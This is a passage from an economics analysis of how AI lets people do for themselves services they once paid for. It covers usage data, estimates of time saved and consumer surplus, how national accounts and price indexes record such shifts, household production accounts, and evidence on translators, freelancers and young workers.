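Chatbot companies have far more recent data, but it mostly covers what people ask. In *Google's AI & Economy ATLAS v1.0*, Iscenko, Strand and colleagues (2026) classified 14.65 million interactions with Google's AI products from two weeks in April 2026. In the Gemini app and Google's AI search, over 86 per cent of conversations were unrelated to paid work. Leisure accounted for 26 per cent of all conversations, education for 21 per cent and household activities for 11 per cent.

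Iscenko and colleagues compared Americans' conversations with AI to the American Time Use Survey, in which people record everything they did on one day. Government services and civic duties took up almost 20 times as large a share of conversations as of people's time. The ratio was more than seven for professional and personal care services, and nearly three for shopping. Repairing one's own appliances and vehicles also ranked among the ten detailed activities most over-represented in conversations. Eating and drinking took up about 18 times as large a share of people's time as of conversations.

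These ratios suggest that people turn to AI for the kinds of service they might otherwise pay for. But a ratio can also be high because the activity takes little time. If people spent 0.2 per cent of their time on something and asked 4 per cent of their questions about it, the ratio would be 20. The survey's categories for professional services also include time spent using those services. Google's comparison can therefore match a question about a lease, from someone who may be trying to avoid hiring a lawyer, with the time other people spend with lawyers.

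Nearly half of the medical, legal, financial and government conversations took place outside nine-to-five office hours. Iscenko and colleagues see this as AI providing such help around the clock. Help at any hour is convenient, but a nine-to-five week covers only 40 of the roughly 112 hours that people are awake. If people asked these questions evenly throughout their waking hours, nearly two-thirds of the conversations would fall outside office hours, more than the share observed.

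None of this measures time saved. Asking AI about a visa might spare someone an hour on hold, or it might reveal two more forms to fill in. Someone with a broken dishwasher may start three conversations because the first two gave bad advice, which makes AI look more useful in the data than if the first answer had worked. Other people ask about things they wouldn't have spent time on before. Iscenko and colleagues acknowledge that a completed conversation doesn't show that the user succeeded, saved time or gained anything of economic value.

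OpenAI's data also show heavy use outside work. *How People Use ChatGPT*, by Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, found that the non-work share of messages rose from 53 to over 70 per cent in a year, according to United Nations University's summary, *What Over 2.5 Billion Daily Messages Reveal About How People Use ChatGPT*. The work-related share kept falling until December 2025, according to Axios' *More personal ChatGPT use could boost ads* (2026). But OpenAI's *How ChatGPT adoption broadened in early 2026* (2026) explains that such figures leave out its business and education products and its coding tool. The measured non-work share therefore rises when employees move their work from personal accounts to company ones, even if nobody uses ChatGPT more at home.

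Chatterji and colleagues, as quoted in National Review, judge AI's effect on home production to be "on a similar scale and possibly larger" compared with its effect on paid work. Message counts alone can't establish that, because one message at work might save an hour while ten messages at home might save no time.

### Rebuilding the $100 billion estimate

Iscenko and colleagues also put a price on the time AI might save. If it saved Americans an average of 30 minutes a week on household work, they estimate, the gain could be worth about $100 billion a year. The calculation is

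annual value = *N* × (*m*/60) × 52 × *w*

where *N* is the number of adults, *m* the minutes each saves a week and *w* the value of an hour. They set *w* at $12.02, a wage that the Bureau of Economic Analysis uses to value household work. Their other results imply that *N* is about 268 million.

Saving 30 minutes a week adds up to 26 hours a year, worth $313 per person and $84 billion in total. The total is proportional to both the time saved and the value of an hour, so it would reach $100 billion if adults saved about 36 minutes a week or if an hour were worth about $14.40.

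| Minutes saved a week | People | Value of an hour | Annual value |
|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 268 million | $12.02 | $84 billion |
| 5.3 | 268 million | $12.02 | $15 billion |
| 53 | 268 million | $12.02 | $149 billion |
| 30 | 115 million | $12.02 | $36 billion |
| 30 | 268 million | $25 | $174 billion |
| 10 minutes lost | 268 million | $12.02 | −$28 billion |

The number of minutes saved is the least certain part of the estimate. Iscenko and colleagues assumed, rather than measured, savings of 0.5 to 5 per cent of the 17.8 hours a week that the average American spends on household work, which gives the 5.3 and 53 minutes in the table. This range is much more cautious than the results of Blank and colleagues, which Iscenko and colleagues cite. But most of the 17.8 hours go on cooking, cleaning, child care and similar work, where AI can help with the planning but not the physical tasks. Their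 list of household work leaves out legal, medical and government business, which makes up a much larger share of people's AI use than of their time.

An average over all adults includes people who never use AI, so the number of users matters. In *What is Generative AI Worth?*, Brynjolfsson, Collis and colleagues (2026) estimate that there are about 115 million American users aged 18 to 64. If only these users saved time, they would have to save an average of about 70 minutes a week to bring the average for all adults to 30 minutes.

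In principle, the time-use survey could test the estimate. Thirty minutes a week is about four minutes a day, and Coyle and colleagues report that most detailed activities in the survey changed by only about five minutes in the two decades to 2024. A four-minute saving would therefore be noticeable if it all came from shopping, but hard to detect if it were spread over ten activities. Total chore time might not fall at all if people raised their standards, as Cowan found they did with washing machines.

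The right value for an hour is also debatable. Iscenko and colleagues note that they did not adjust the $12.02 for the last five years of inflation, and that legal or tax help would command a higher wage. But a tax preparer's wage shows roughly what it would cost to hire someone. People who finish their own returns an hour sooner gain an hour of their own time, which may be worth more or less than the preparer's wage.

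The method works worst when self-provision replaces a paid service, because people may save money but lose time. In the earlier tax example, a client who used AI instead of paying an accountant $250 saved $170, after allowing for software and likely mistakes, but spent an extra hour. The time-saving formula would count this as a $12 loss and leave out the $170 saving.

### What users would accept to give up AI

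Consumer surplus, the difference between what users would pay for something and what they do pay, covers money as well as time. Brynjolfsson and colleagues estimated it by asking American users whether they would give up all AI chatbots for a month in return for a payment, chosen at random for each person from seven amounts between $1 and $500. They used the answers to estimate the share of users who would refuse any given offer.

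| | July 2025 | March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Mean value per user, per month | $98.00 | $124.50 |
| Median value per user, per month | $3.39 | $11.48 |
| Users aged 18 to 64 | 98.8 million | 115.3 million |
| Consumer surplus per year | $116 billion | $172 billion |

The totals are the mean multiplied by the number of users and by 12 months. The mean is more than ten times the median because a minority of users value AI very highly. In March 2026, 12 per cent refused even $500. Counting each of them at $500 accounts for about $60 of the mean, or nearly half. Some might have demanded much more, so the cap could make the estimate too low. But the estimate could also be too high, because the offers were hypothetical and a person who refuses $500 in a survey might accept it in cash.

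The $172 billion covers more than the value of what people do for themselves at home. Almost half of the users surveyed in March used AI for work, and some might refuse $500 because they rely on a chatbot in their job. The figure also includes conversations that people have purely for enjoyment.

Collis earlier estimated the surplus for 2024 at $97 billion, using the same $98 a month and 82.3 million users. The rise to $116 billion in July 2025 therefore came entirely from growth in the number of users. Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *What is generative AI worth?* puts the surplus at $183 billion in July 2026, 58 per cent more than a year before. The value per user fell slightly between March and July 2026, while the number of users kept growing. March falls in the tax season and the school term, when people may have more use for a chatbot, so comparing July with July is safer.

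Adding the $172 billion to Google's $100 billion would count some of the same benefits twice. Suppose AI saves someone two hours of paperwork a month, worth $20 an hour, and provides $10 worth of entertainment. That person would want $50 to give it up for the month. Valuing the time saved gives $40, and the survey gives $50. The total benefit is $50, not $90, because the survey figure already includes the saved time.

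Iscenko and colleagues say their estimates are not far from the $172 billion figure. The comparison supports that figure only weakly, because their scenarios range from $15 billion to $149 billion and exclude the work and leisure uses that the survey includes.

Consumer surplus also leaves out the income professionals lose. If a chatbot saves someone a solicitor's $300 fee for a will, that person may want up to $300 more to give up the chatbot that month. The solicitor loses the same $300 but has a few hours free. How much the economy gains depends on how the solicitor uses those hours.

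## How the shift would appear in GDP and productivity

When a solicitor loses a $300 fee, the effect on GDP depends largely on what the solicitor does with the few hours freed up. The household can also spend the $300 on something else or save it. A hypothetical example with 1,000 households shows both effects.

### When households stop buying a service

In this example, each household pays a lawyer $300 a year for a document. Lawyers and AI companies buy nothing from other firms, so all their sales are value added. Then 400 of the households switch to an AI service that charges $20 a year. Spending on lawyers falls by $120,000, spending on AI rises by $8,000, and those households have $112,000 left over. The table shows what they and the statisticians might do next, with amounts in thousands of dollars.

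| | Legal services | AI service | Other purchases | Less imports | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the switch | 300 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 300 |
| Households spend the saving | 180 | 8 | 112 | 0 | 300 |
| Households don't spend it | 180 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 188 |
| Imported AI, saving spent | 180 | 8 | 112 | −8 | 292 |
| Imported AI, saving not spent | 180 | 8 | 0 | −8 | 180 |
| Free AI, saving spent | 180 | 0 | 120 | 0 | 300 |
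| Free AI, saving not spent | 180 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 180 |

If the households spend the $112,000 on restaurant meals and home repairs, and the displaced legal staff find work in those trades, GDP stays at $300,000, but legal services make up a smaller share of it. If the households leave the money in the bank and nobody borrows it to spend, GDP drops to $188,000. The drop may not last, because central banks usually respond to lower spending by cutting interest rates, which encourages firms and other households to borrow and spend.

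Imported AI makes a small difference because GDP covers only domestic production. Statisticians therefore deduct imports from total spending. Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*, note that American and Chinese companies control the largest AI laboratories, with France's Mistral the notable exception. An Italian household that pays for an American chatbot is mostly buying an import. In the example, GDP falls by $8,000 even if the households spend everything they saved, unless foreigners use that $8,000 to buy more of the country's exports.

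When the AI is free, the households save the full $120,000. Suppose the AI company spends $500 on electricity to serve these 400 households and investors cover the loss. The electricity company's value added rises by $500 and the AI company's falls by $500, so the free service adds nothing to GDP.

Over a longer period, GDP can be treated as paid hours multiplied by the value added per hour. Suppose the lost legal work took 1,200 hours at $100 an hour. If the displaced staff found no other work, GDP would stay at $188,000. If they all found jobs in which they produced $60 an hour, they would add $72,000 and GDP would settle at $260,000. A lasting fall therefore requires people to do less paid work or less productive paid work. Customers can also cause a lasting fall, for example by turning down overtime to do their own paperwork.

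GDP falls to $260,000, but the households still have 1,000 documents, plus $72,000 of other things. It falls because 400 of the documents now count toward GDP at $20 each instead of $300.

Other changes would easily hide this shift in total GDP. Carpinelli and her co-authors report that American investment in information technology grew at annual rates of 36, 20 and 5 per cent in the first three quarters of 2025, as companies equipped data centres. Much of the equipment was imported, which reduced the investment's contribution to GDP. But the AI boom could still raise GDP through construction while lowering household spending on lawyers.

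### When a firm stops buying a service

A whole company's accounts help test SemiAnalysis's claim that replacing a $10,000 service with $10 of AI lowers GDP by $9,990. Suppose the company sells $100,000 of furniture to households and buys nothing except this service.

| | Sales | Purchases from other firms | Company's value added | Supplier's value added | AI company's value added | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
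| Buys the service | $100,000 | $10,000 | $90,000 | $10,000 | $0 | $100,000 |
| Uses AI, same prices | $100,000 | $10 | $99,990 | $0 | $10 | $100,000 |
| Uses AI, cuts prices by the whole saving | $90,010 | $10 | $90,000 | $0 | $10 | $90,010 |

The supplier loses $10,000 of value added, but the furniture company gains $9,990 and the AI company gains $10. GDP doesn't change at first, but money that paid the supplier's staff becomes profit for the furniture company. If its shareholders spend less of that money than the supplier's staff did, total spending may fall later.

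Competition may force the company to pass the saving on to households. Its sales then fall to $90,010, and nominal GDP does fall by SemiAnalysis's figure of $9,990. But households get the same furniture for 10 per cent less, so real GDP, which is adjusted for price changes, stays the same. Households also have $9,990 to spend on other things, and if the supplier's former staff find jobs producing them, real GDP rises.

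SemiAnalysis would be right if the buyer were a government. Coyle and Poquiz point out that statisticians often value public services at the cost of their inputs. If a city council replaced the same $10,000 service with $10 of AI, the measured value of its services and GDP would both fall by $9,990, even if residents noticed no difference.

Measured investment can also fall when firms use AI to make things they would otherwise buy and use for years. When a company pays $10,000 for custom software, national accountants treat the purchase as investment, which counts in GDP. If an employee produces the same software with $10 of AI in a few spare minutes, statisticians will normally value it at what it cost to make. Measured investment is then nearly $10,000 lower, although the company has the same program. Coyle and Poquiz also mention this problem for designs, written material and video, since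 AI can produce them for almost nothing.

Most business use of AI is closer to the furniture company's. Korinek and McKelvey (2026) observe in *Measuring the AI Economy* that most AI production counts as an intermediate good under standard accounting, so it nets out of final GDP. In such cases the accounts can attribute the benefit to the wrong industry or record it late, but they don't leave it out as they do with a home-made will.

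### Why price indexes miss the switch

Real GDP should rise when people get the same thing for less money, but whether it does depends on how statisticians measure prices. They usually follow the price of the same service from the same kind of supplier over time. If a lawyer raises the fee for a document from $300 to $309, the price index goes up by 3 per cent. If a client leaves the lawyer for a $20 AI service, neither supplier has changed its price, so the index stays the same.

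In the household example, spending on documents falls from $300,000 to $188,000. Because statisticians record no change in prices, they conclude that the quantity has fallen by 37 per cent. If they treated the two kinds of document as identical, they would find that the average price had fallen by 37 per cent and the quantity was still 1,000.

An AI document is probably worth something, but less than a lawyer's, because the client does more of the work and may have nobody to sue if the document is faulty. If each AI document is worth 60 per cent as much as a lawyer's, the real value of all the documents is $252,000 at the old prices, and the statistics would overstate the fall by $64,000.

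Korinek and McKelvey cite an earlier case of this problem, which economists call new-good bias. In 1999, Jerry Hausman found that the official US price index for telecommunications had overstated inflation by about 2.3 percentage points a year because it did not account for the arrival of mobile phones. The index left out the gain to people who bought a mobile phone and could do things that were impossible with a landline.

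Better price indexes for AI wouldn't be enough to solve the problem. Korinek and McKelvey built one from the lowest price of models at each level of performance. The price per token (a word or fragment of a word) fell by about 97 per cent a year. Because answers also became about 2.2 times as long, they estimate that the price of AI output fell by 94 per cent a year, so a dollar bought roughly 16 times as much as a year earlier. Following standard practice, they add each new level of performance only in the month after it appears, to avoid inflating the index. As a result, the index starts from the AI's own first price and never compares it with a lawyer's.

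Such an index can also overstate the gain. If the 400 households spent another $8,000 on AI the following year, a 16-fold adjustment would count that as $128,000 of output at the previous year's prices. That is more than they used to spend on lawyers, yet they would still have only 400 documents. Korinek and McKelvey acknowledge that better performance on tests may not translate into economic value.

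American statisticians have had trouble measuring even the prices lawyers charge. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA) used the consumer price index for legal services to convert household spending on those services into quantities. According to BEA's *Preview of the 2026 Annual Update of the National Economic Accounts* (2026), the Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS) last published that index for September 2024. BEA then relied on unpublished values, which did not meet BLS's quality standards and had become erratic.

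BEA planned an update, starting on 30 September 2026, that would replace the index from 2024 onwards with one based on the prices producers charge for legal services households use. The new index should be steadier, but it will still track what law firms charge, so it won't reflect clients who switch to a chatbot.

The choice of price index noticeably affects measured purchases. Before the change, the FRED database, run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, showed the consumer price of legal services in the accounts rising by 10.6 per cent between 2023 and 2025. If the true rise was half as large, households bought about 5 per cent more legal services in 2025 than the figures implied. An error of that size could hide a real loss of clients to AI or falsely suggest one. Zhang and colleagues' finding that real household spending on legal services remains above trend therefore needs checking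 against the revised figures.

SemiAnalysis regards the legal price index as little more than a measure of lawyers' pay. The index rose 4.6-fold between 1987 and September 2024, while the firm says the price of a basic will fell by more than half. Both could be true, since wills are only a small part of what lawyers sell. But if most legal work became quicker over those decades and the index did not reflect it, the statistics were already underestimating legal output before chatbots.

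### When the customer's hours are missing

Suppose a shop produces $2,000 of value added a week with 80 hours of staff time, or $25 an hour. It installs self-service tills and needs only 40 staff hours, while its customers spend an extra 50 hours a week scanning and packing. If value added stays at $2,000, official productivity doubles to $50 an hour. If the customers' time is counted too, productivity falls to about $22 an hour, because the same $2,000 now takes 90 hours of work.

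The result depends heavily on how many extra hours customers spend. If they spent 40, productivity would be the same as before, and if they spent only 10, productivity would be $40 an hour. Self-service petrol saves labour because it takes drivers so little extra time, and counting every minute at the pump as extra work would be misleading.

Basker and colleagues say the statistics can be seen either as omitting customers' work, a separate input, or as underestimating total labour, which includes that work. Either way, measured productivity rises too much as self-service spreads. With about a quarter fewer attendants per pump, fuel sold per attendant would rise by about a third even if nobody worked any faster.

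This inflates growth only while customers are taking over the work. Once every station has converted, the level of measured productivity stays too high, but its growth returns to normal. Basker and her co-authors add that the product has changed, because drivers used to buy both petrol and the service of pumping it. If a station charges less for self-service petrol, part of the difference reflects the missing service. A price index that treats the whole difference as a price cut will overstate real output.

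The effect is different when customers leave a business altogether, because both the output they bought and the paid hours that went into it drop out of the statistics. In the legal example, lawyers originally took 3,000 hours to produce 1,000 documents. After 400 households switch to preparing their own, lawyers produce $180,000 of documents in 1,800 hours, so their official productivity is still $100 an hour, however long the households take. If each household spends two hours on its document, the 1,000 documents take 2,600 hours in total, and true productivity has risen by about 15 per cent. If each spends five hours, the total is 3,800 hours and true productivity has fallen by about a fifth.

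If lawyers lose their least valuable work first, official productivity can rise in law while falling in the economy as a whole. Suppose a law firm spends 600 hours on simple documents that bring in $100 an hour and 400 hours on disputes that bring in $200 an hour, for an average of $140. If it loses all the simple documents, its average rises to $200, although no lawyer has become more productive. If the displaced staff then take jobs in which they produce $50 an hour, the average for all 1,000 hours falls from $140 to $110.

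Self-service therefore raises measured productivity in shops that keep their customers, as Frey claims. When the work leaves the business for the household, it can lower measured productivity, as Coyle claims, provided the work was more productive than what replaces it or was improving faster than what remains. A single productivity figure for the whole economy would combine both effects with everything else that changes it.

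### What household work adds to GDP

Statisticians need a satellite account to include the customers' unpaid work. BEA has compiled one for almost 30 years, but earlier versions gave only the total value added by households. The expanded version presented in Bridgman (2026), *Introducing Expanded Indicators in the U.S. Household Production Economic Statistics*, divides household work into seven services and shows them alongside the industries that sell something similar.

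In 2024, household production made up 16 per cent of an extended GDP that includes it and 30 per cent of extended consumption. The share of consumption is higher partly because households produce only for their own consumption, while GDP also includes investment and government services. Bridgman's measure of consumption also counts ingredients in the value of a home-cooked meal, to make it comparable with a restaurant bill. In 2003 the shares were 18 and 33 per cent, so the measured importance of household work did not increase over the two decades in which people began booking flights and banking online.

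*Unpaid Household Work*, published by the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) in September 2026, estimates that unpaid household work was worth at least $5.6 trillion to $6.0 trillion in 2024, or 19.2 to 20.2 per cent of GDP. These figures leave out time parents spend watching children while doing something else. The percentages are higher than BEA's 16 per cent mainly because GAO compares household work with ordinary GDP, while BEA compares it with a total that includes household work. Bridgman's tables imply about $5.6 trillion, so the two estimates are close in dollar terms.

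Despite that agreement, the dollar value is imprecise because it depends on how an hour of unpaid work is valued. GAO values a typical day's 3.72 hours at around $70, or roughly $19 an hour. Google's estimate of the time AI might save uses a wage of $12.02, which is more than a third lower. Statistics Canada estimated that unpaid work was worth between 25.2 and 37.2 per cent of the country's GDP in 2019, depending on the valuation method.

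Including household work also slightly lowers measured GDP growth. Osmonbekov (2026), in *$6 trillion a year in unpaid labor isn't counted in GDP*, reports GAO's comparison for 1965 to 2020, in which GDP grew by 6.3 per cent a year on the usual definition and 6.1 per cent with household work included. At these rates, GDP grows about 29-fold over the 55 years on the usual definition and about 26-fold with household work included. Both rates include inflation. Bridgman, Craig and Kanal (2022), in *Accounting for Household Production in the National Accounts*, explain that BEA's long-run tables use current prices because BEA has no price indexes for the separate kinds of household work.

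The economist Nancy Folbre told Osmonbekov that women's move into paid jobs "artificially boosted" growth, much as Coyle argues about the 1970s and 1980s. But the gap of 0.2 percentage points doesn't measure how much work moved from households to paid workers. Bridgman finds that the household share has declined mainly because people buy more of the services that markets have always dominated, such as health care, rather than because they pay others to do their chores. GDP with household work included could therefore have grown more slowly than GDP without it even if families had kept doing all their own chores.

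If people began writing their own wills, BEA's new extended tables would also not show the work moving from law firms to homes. A home-made will would come under household management, which covers paperwork and home maintenance. Household management and gardening together were worth $989 billion in 2024. Bridgman compares this work with businesses that provide administrative support and waste management, because the whole category needs some market equivalent.

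### When saved time counts as lost output

A more serious problem is how satellite accounts value what households produce. Marszalek (2025), in *Households' invisible input to the economy*, reports that statisticians have agreed to use the input method, which adds up what goes into production instead of valuing what comes out. In Bridgman's version,

value of household output = *RK* + *WL* + *PM*

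where *K* is the stock of equipment and *R* the cost of using it, *L* is hours of work and *W* the hourly wage of a paid household worker, and *M* is materials and *P* their price. Labour is by far the most important of these for paperwork.

Suppose someone takes ten hours to write a will without help. At $15 an hour, the account values the work at $150. With a free chatbot, the same will takes two hours and is valued at $30. Measured output falls by 80 per cent, although the person has the same will and eight extra hours. Someone who works slowly also appears to produce more than someone who finishes the same task quickly.

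Suppose AI saved American adults half an hour of chores a week, the figure in Google's estimate, worth $84 billion a year. If they spent that time watching television, an account that valued household work at the wage Google used would show household output falling by $84 billion, or about 1.5 per cent. If they spent it on other chores, measured output would stay the same, even though they had done more.

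The method also leaves out most of the equipment that makes the saving possible. Bridgman excludes home computers because people use them for leisure as well as work. The AI company owns the model and the data centre, so they are not household capital. Coyle and Poquiz warn that valuing household output mainly by labour will become less accurate as machines do more of the work, and they call for separate measures of household productivity and capital.

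Changes in wages can distort the figures too. Bridgman and colleagues found that Americans' hours of household work rose from 300 billion to 308 billion in 2020, an increase of under 3 per cent. But the wage of household workers rose from $10.93 to $12.71 an hour, so the estimated value of the labour rose by 19 per cent. They adjusted for inflation using a general price index for services, so part of the pay rise would appear as extra household output unless that index rose by as much as the wage. They argue that some of the increase may be genuine, since a clean house is worth more to people who have to stay in it.

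Part of GDP may soon have a similar problem. BEA planned to estimate the quantity of portfolio management and investment advice from the industry's employment data, instead of dividing spending by a price index. If that estimate follows only the number of people employed, an adviser who uses AI to serve twice as many clients will not raise measured output. If advisers lose their jobs because clients manage their own savings with AI, measured output will fall with employment.

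Statisticians could instead count what households produce and value it at the market price, as Landefeld and colleagues did with the home-built deck. Two home-made wills would then count as two wills, however long they took to write. But nobody counts home-made wills, and statisticians would have to judge how good they were. They would also need to choose a price. If lawyers charge $300 and an AI service charges $20, the estimated value of a million home-made wills could be $300 million or $20 million.

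### What the 2025 accounting standard changes

The United Nations kept unpaid household services outside GDP in the System of National Accounts 2025. Before that decision, a United Nations guidance note discussed widening the production boundary to include these services, and possibly putting a monetary value on leisure as well. The less drastic options were to keep household work in separate tables or to record only the hours.

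The new standard gives household work a more prominent place beside the main accounts. Zwijnenburg and Payne list three new chapters on well-being and sustainability. In a draft of the well-being chapter, the United Nations groups unpaid household services with the services nature provides, as things statisticians can measure in extended accounts and connect to GDP. Bridgman took the seven categories in BEA's new account from this chapter. The standard also suggests a type of table that shows household and market production side by side. If more countries adopt the same categories, it will be easier to compare countries, but any account that values output by hours will have the same flaw.

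The changes within GDP mostly concern businesses. Coyle and Poquiz explain that the standard treats AI as a distinct type of software and records data as an asset, which statisticians will normally value at the cost of producing it. When an AI company pays people to collect and label training data, more of that spending will count as investment. BEA also planned to release experimental statistics on the size of the American AI economy in 2026. A country that adopted these changes would record more fully what it cost to build a chatbot. But if someone there used the chatbot to write a will in two hours, official statistics might record the drafting only as two hours of household management in a separate account.

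## What the employment data show

Payroll records can show that a law firm has hired fewer trainees, but not why. The firm may have automated the trainees' drafting, or businesses and families may be writing their own leases and wills.

### Telling the causes apart

It would also help to have records of the law firm's revenue, its number of clients, the hours those clients spend on the work themselves, and who is paying for AI.

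| | Law firm automates | Business client does the work | Household does the work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law firm's revenue | Steady, or lower if it cuts fees | Falls | Falls |
| Number of clients | Steady or rising | Fewer businesses, or smaller orders from them | Fewer households |
| Client's own hours | Little change | More paid staff time | More unpaid time |
| Who pays for AI | The law firm | The business | The household, unless it uses a free chatbot |

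The number of clients is often more informative than revenue. A firm that halves its fee for a will and sells as many as before loses half its income from wills without losing a client. Even a loss of clients doesn't prove that people are doing the work themselves, because they may have gone to a cheaper online firm.

Payroll records also leave out the self-employed. If a solicitor who practises alone loses half their clients, the payroll count does not change. This matters for self-provision because many people who sell services to households work alone or in very small firms.

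Few datasets include even two of the four records. The best evidence comes from translation and online freelancing, where researchers can see customers using the new tools or shifting their spending.

### Translators

Free machine translation was widely available long before ChatGPT. Llanos-Paredes and Frey studied 695 local labour markets in the United States after 2010, when Google released Translate as a phone app. Translator employment did worse where people used the app more. To check whether the app was the cause, they used an instrument, as Blank and colleagues did for household browsing. They also ran placebo tests, which look for an effect where there shouldn't be one.

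In an essay for the Convoco foundation, Frey estimates the effect at about 28,000 fewer translator jobs between 2010 and 2023. Most of these jobs were never created, as may have happened with bank tellers after the cash machine. The Financial Times' *How AI has de-skilled translation* reports that the number of American translators and interpreters rose steeply until around 2010, then grew very slowly.

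The industry kept most of its customers. According to Frey, its American revenue rose from $33.5 billion in 2012 to $37 billion in 2021, or by about 10 per cent. Consumer prices rose by about 18 per cent over the same years, so revenue fell by roughly 6 per cent after inflation. That fall could reflect some customers leaving, agencies charging less because they had automated part of the work, or both.

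The study used local interest in Google Translate as its measure of use. Those users include tourists reading menus, nurses talking to patients and translators checking a phrase. Few of the tourists would have hired anyone, but the nurses' employers might have hired interpreters or recruited bilingual staff. Llanos-Paredes and Frey found that demand for workers who spoke Spanish, Chinese, Japanese, French or German also weakened where machine translation spread. Those workers' translation tasks probably passed to other employees, who do them with an app during paid hours.

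Translation agencies have automated too. According to the Financial Times, many now run subtitle scripts through a machine and pay freelancers only to correct the result. One large agency cut its rate from $5 to $1.50 per minute of video, so a translator has to work more than three times as fast to earn the same hourly income. Translators told the newspaper that careful checking is often harder than translating, because they have to examine two texts at once. Some experienced translators refuse the work, and some companies have begun to skip the human check.

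Translators' share of American employment is now almost 20 per cent below its peak, and their typical pay has fallen below the national average. These figures cover only employees, and freelancers have probably done worse. Some of this decline has nothing to do with customers doing the work themselves. For example, a television company may still buy subtitles from an agency that now makes them by machine.

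### Freelancers on online platforms

Websites such as Upwork and Fiverr, where clients hire freelancers for individual jobs, show changes in demand sooner than payrolls do. Most studies of these sites use difference-in-differences, which subtracts the change in a comparison group from the change in the group that AI affects. If translation jobs fell by 12 per cent while construction design jobs fell by 3 per cent, the estimated effect of AI would be a fall of 9 percentage points.

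*AI and Jobs* (2023) made that comparison, using 2,276 matched freelancers. After ChatGPT's release, translators accepted 9.0 per cent fewer translation jobs than they would have if they had followed the designers' trend. *When AI Agents Compete for Jobs* (2025) summarises two later studies. Demirci and colleagues found that postings for writing and coding fell by 21 per cent compared with more manual work, and those for image creation by 17 per cent. Teutloff and colleagues found the sharpest falls in short jobs, which are probably the easiest for a client to take over. Skilled freelancers in fields such as machine learning found more work, while beginners in the same fields found less.

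*AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study of Google Translate in which freelance translators lost jobs and earned less, with no significant change in their prices. The subtitle translators, by contrast, kept some of the work but at much lower rates.

The drop in postings doesn't show what clients did instead. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) compares Upwork postings with ChatGPT use. Content writing's share of ChatGPT activity in early 2025 was about three times its share of Upwork postings in early 2023, and postings for it dropped sharply. This pattern is consistent with clients writing their own copy. But the people who write with ChatGPT may not be the people who used to hire on Upwork, and changes in clients' needs and in specialised software also affected demand.

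Spending records show how the same buyer's purchases change over time. *Payrolls to Prompts* (Stevens, 2026) uses data from Stevens's employer, Ramp, which handles card payments and bills for businesses. The study covers firms that were already paying freelance marketplaces in the first half of 2022. Marketplaces' share of total spending fell from 0.66 per cent in late 2021 to 0.14 per cent in the third quarter of 2025, while the share going to OpenAI and Anthropic rose from zero to 2.85 per cent. More than half of the firms that paid a marketplace in the second quarter of 2022 paid none three years later.

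Some of the firms that stopped hiring freelancers would have stopped anyway. A firm that hired a designer for a logo in 2022 may not need another logo in 2025, and Stevens gives no figure for how many firms stop over three ordinary years. The firms that depended most on freelancers also spent significantly more on them in late 2021 than in early 2022, so their spending was already falling before ChatGPT appeared. Stevens acknowledges this but points out that the later fall was much larger and lasted.

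Most of the AI spending can't have come from firms' budgets for freelancers. AI's share of spending rose more than five times as much as the freelance marketplaces' share fell, so firms must also have cut other purchases or spent more overall.

Stevens also compared firms by how heavily they depended on freelancers. Each dollar less spent on marketplaces was associated with about 3 cents more spent on AI at the most dependent firms and about 30 cents more at moderately dependent ones. These figures overstate the saving because they leave out the time that the firms' staff spend on the work. Suppose a firm used to pay a freelancer $1,000 for a brochure and now spends $30 on AI. If an employee who costs $40 an hour spends ten hours on the brochure, the firm saves $570, not $970.

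These studies provide little evidence about households, because the people who take over the work are usually salaried employees. Most clients on freelance platforms are firms, as are all of Ramp's customers. The platform studies are good evidence that customers will take over a service when AI makes it easy, but they don't show that people will do the same in their free time without pay.

If firms have taken work in-house, they might need more staff. In *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs*, Kharazian, Simon and Stevens (2026) linked Ramp's spending data to employment records for 21,559 American firms. In the third that spent most on AI per employee, headcount rose by about 10 per cent over the two years after adoption, relative to similar firms that had not yet adopted AI. Entry-level headcount rose by 12 per cent. Firms that spent less showed no clear change.

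This fits the idea that work moved from freelancers to employees, but the study doesn't track which tasks the new staff do. Firms that adopted AI were already growing faster than others, and the gains were largely in the information sector, which includes software and publishing. Comparing firms by their AI spending can also miss the effect of customers using AI to do the work themselves. A tax preparer who loses clients to ChatGPT may never have bought any AI, so the lost jobs would show up among firms that did not adopt it.

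Fiverr's results are harder to attribute to a single cause. Globes' *Fiverr cuts guidance as AI bites* (2026) reported in July that the company had lowered its revenue forecast and was concentrating on more complex projects. *Fiverr International Q3 Earnings Call Highlights* (Edgeman, 2026) put third-quarter revenue at $90.9 million, above the lowered forecast. Management blamed weak traffic on changes in online search and expected the problem to last into 2027. Like Chegg, Fiverr could be losing visitors because they do the work themselves with AI or because fewer searches lead them to the site.

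### Young workers and the wider economy

Studies of the whole labour market cover far more people but reveal less about customers. In a Federal Reserve staff paper, Carollo and colleagues judge that AI's effects on employment have so far been small and somewhat mixed. They find some evidence of an effect on early-career workers and in a few narrow occupations, and expect most of the change to come later. Most firms still use AI lightly or not at all.

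The most detailed American evidence comes from the payroll company ADP. In *Canaries in the Coal Mine?*, Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen (2026) used its records to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees a month until June 2026. They ranked occupations by exposure, meaning how much of the work a language model could do or speed up. After November 2022, employment rose by about 6 per cent across the sample and by about 4 per cent in the most exposed fifth of occupations. They found no sign of widespread job losses.

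Employment of workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11 per cent in the two most exposed fifths of occupations and grew by about 10 per cent in the other three. If it had also grown by 10 per cent in the exposed occupations, they would have had 110 young workers for every 100 at the start, instead of 89, a shortfall of about 19 per cent. There was no comparable gap among experienced workers. Firms mostly hired fewer young people rather than dismissing those they had, and base pay did not change in the same way as employment.

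Brynjolfsson and colleagues present these results as early indicators and don't claim that AI caused them. The gap shrinks when they allow for differences in education, and it is smaller in national surveys than in ADP's data. Exposed and less exposed occupations also diverged around the pandemic. But the gap persists when they exclude technology firms, and it kept widening long after interest rates peaked, which makes higher borrowing costs a less convincing explanation. Brookings' *Research on AI and the labor market* calls the evidence inconclusive and considers claims of harm to particular groups premature.

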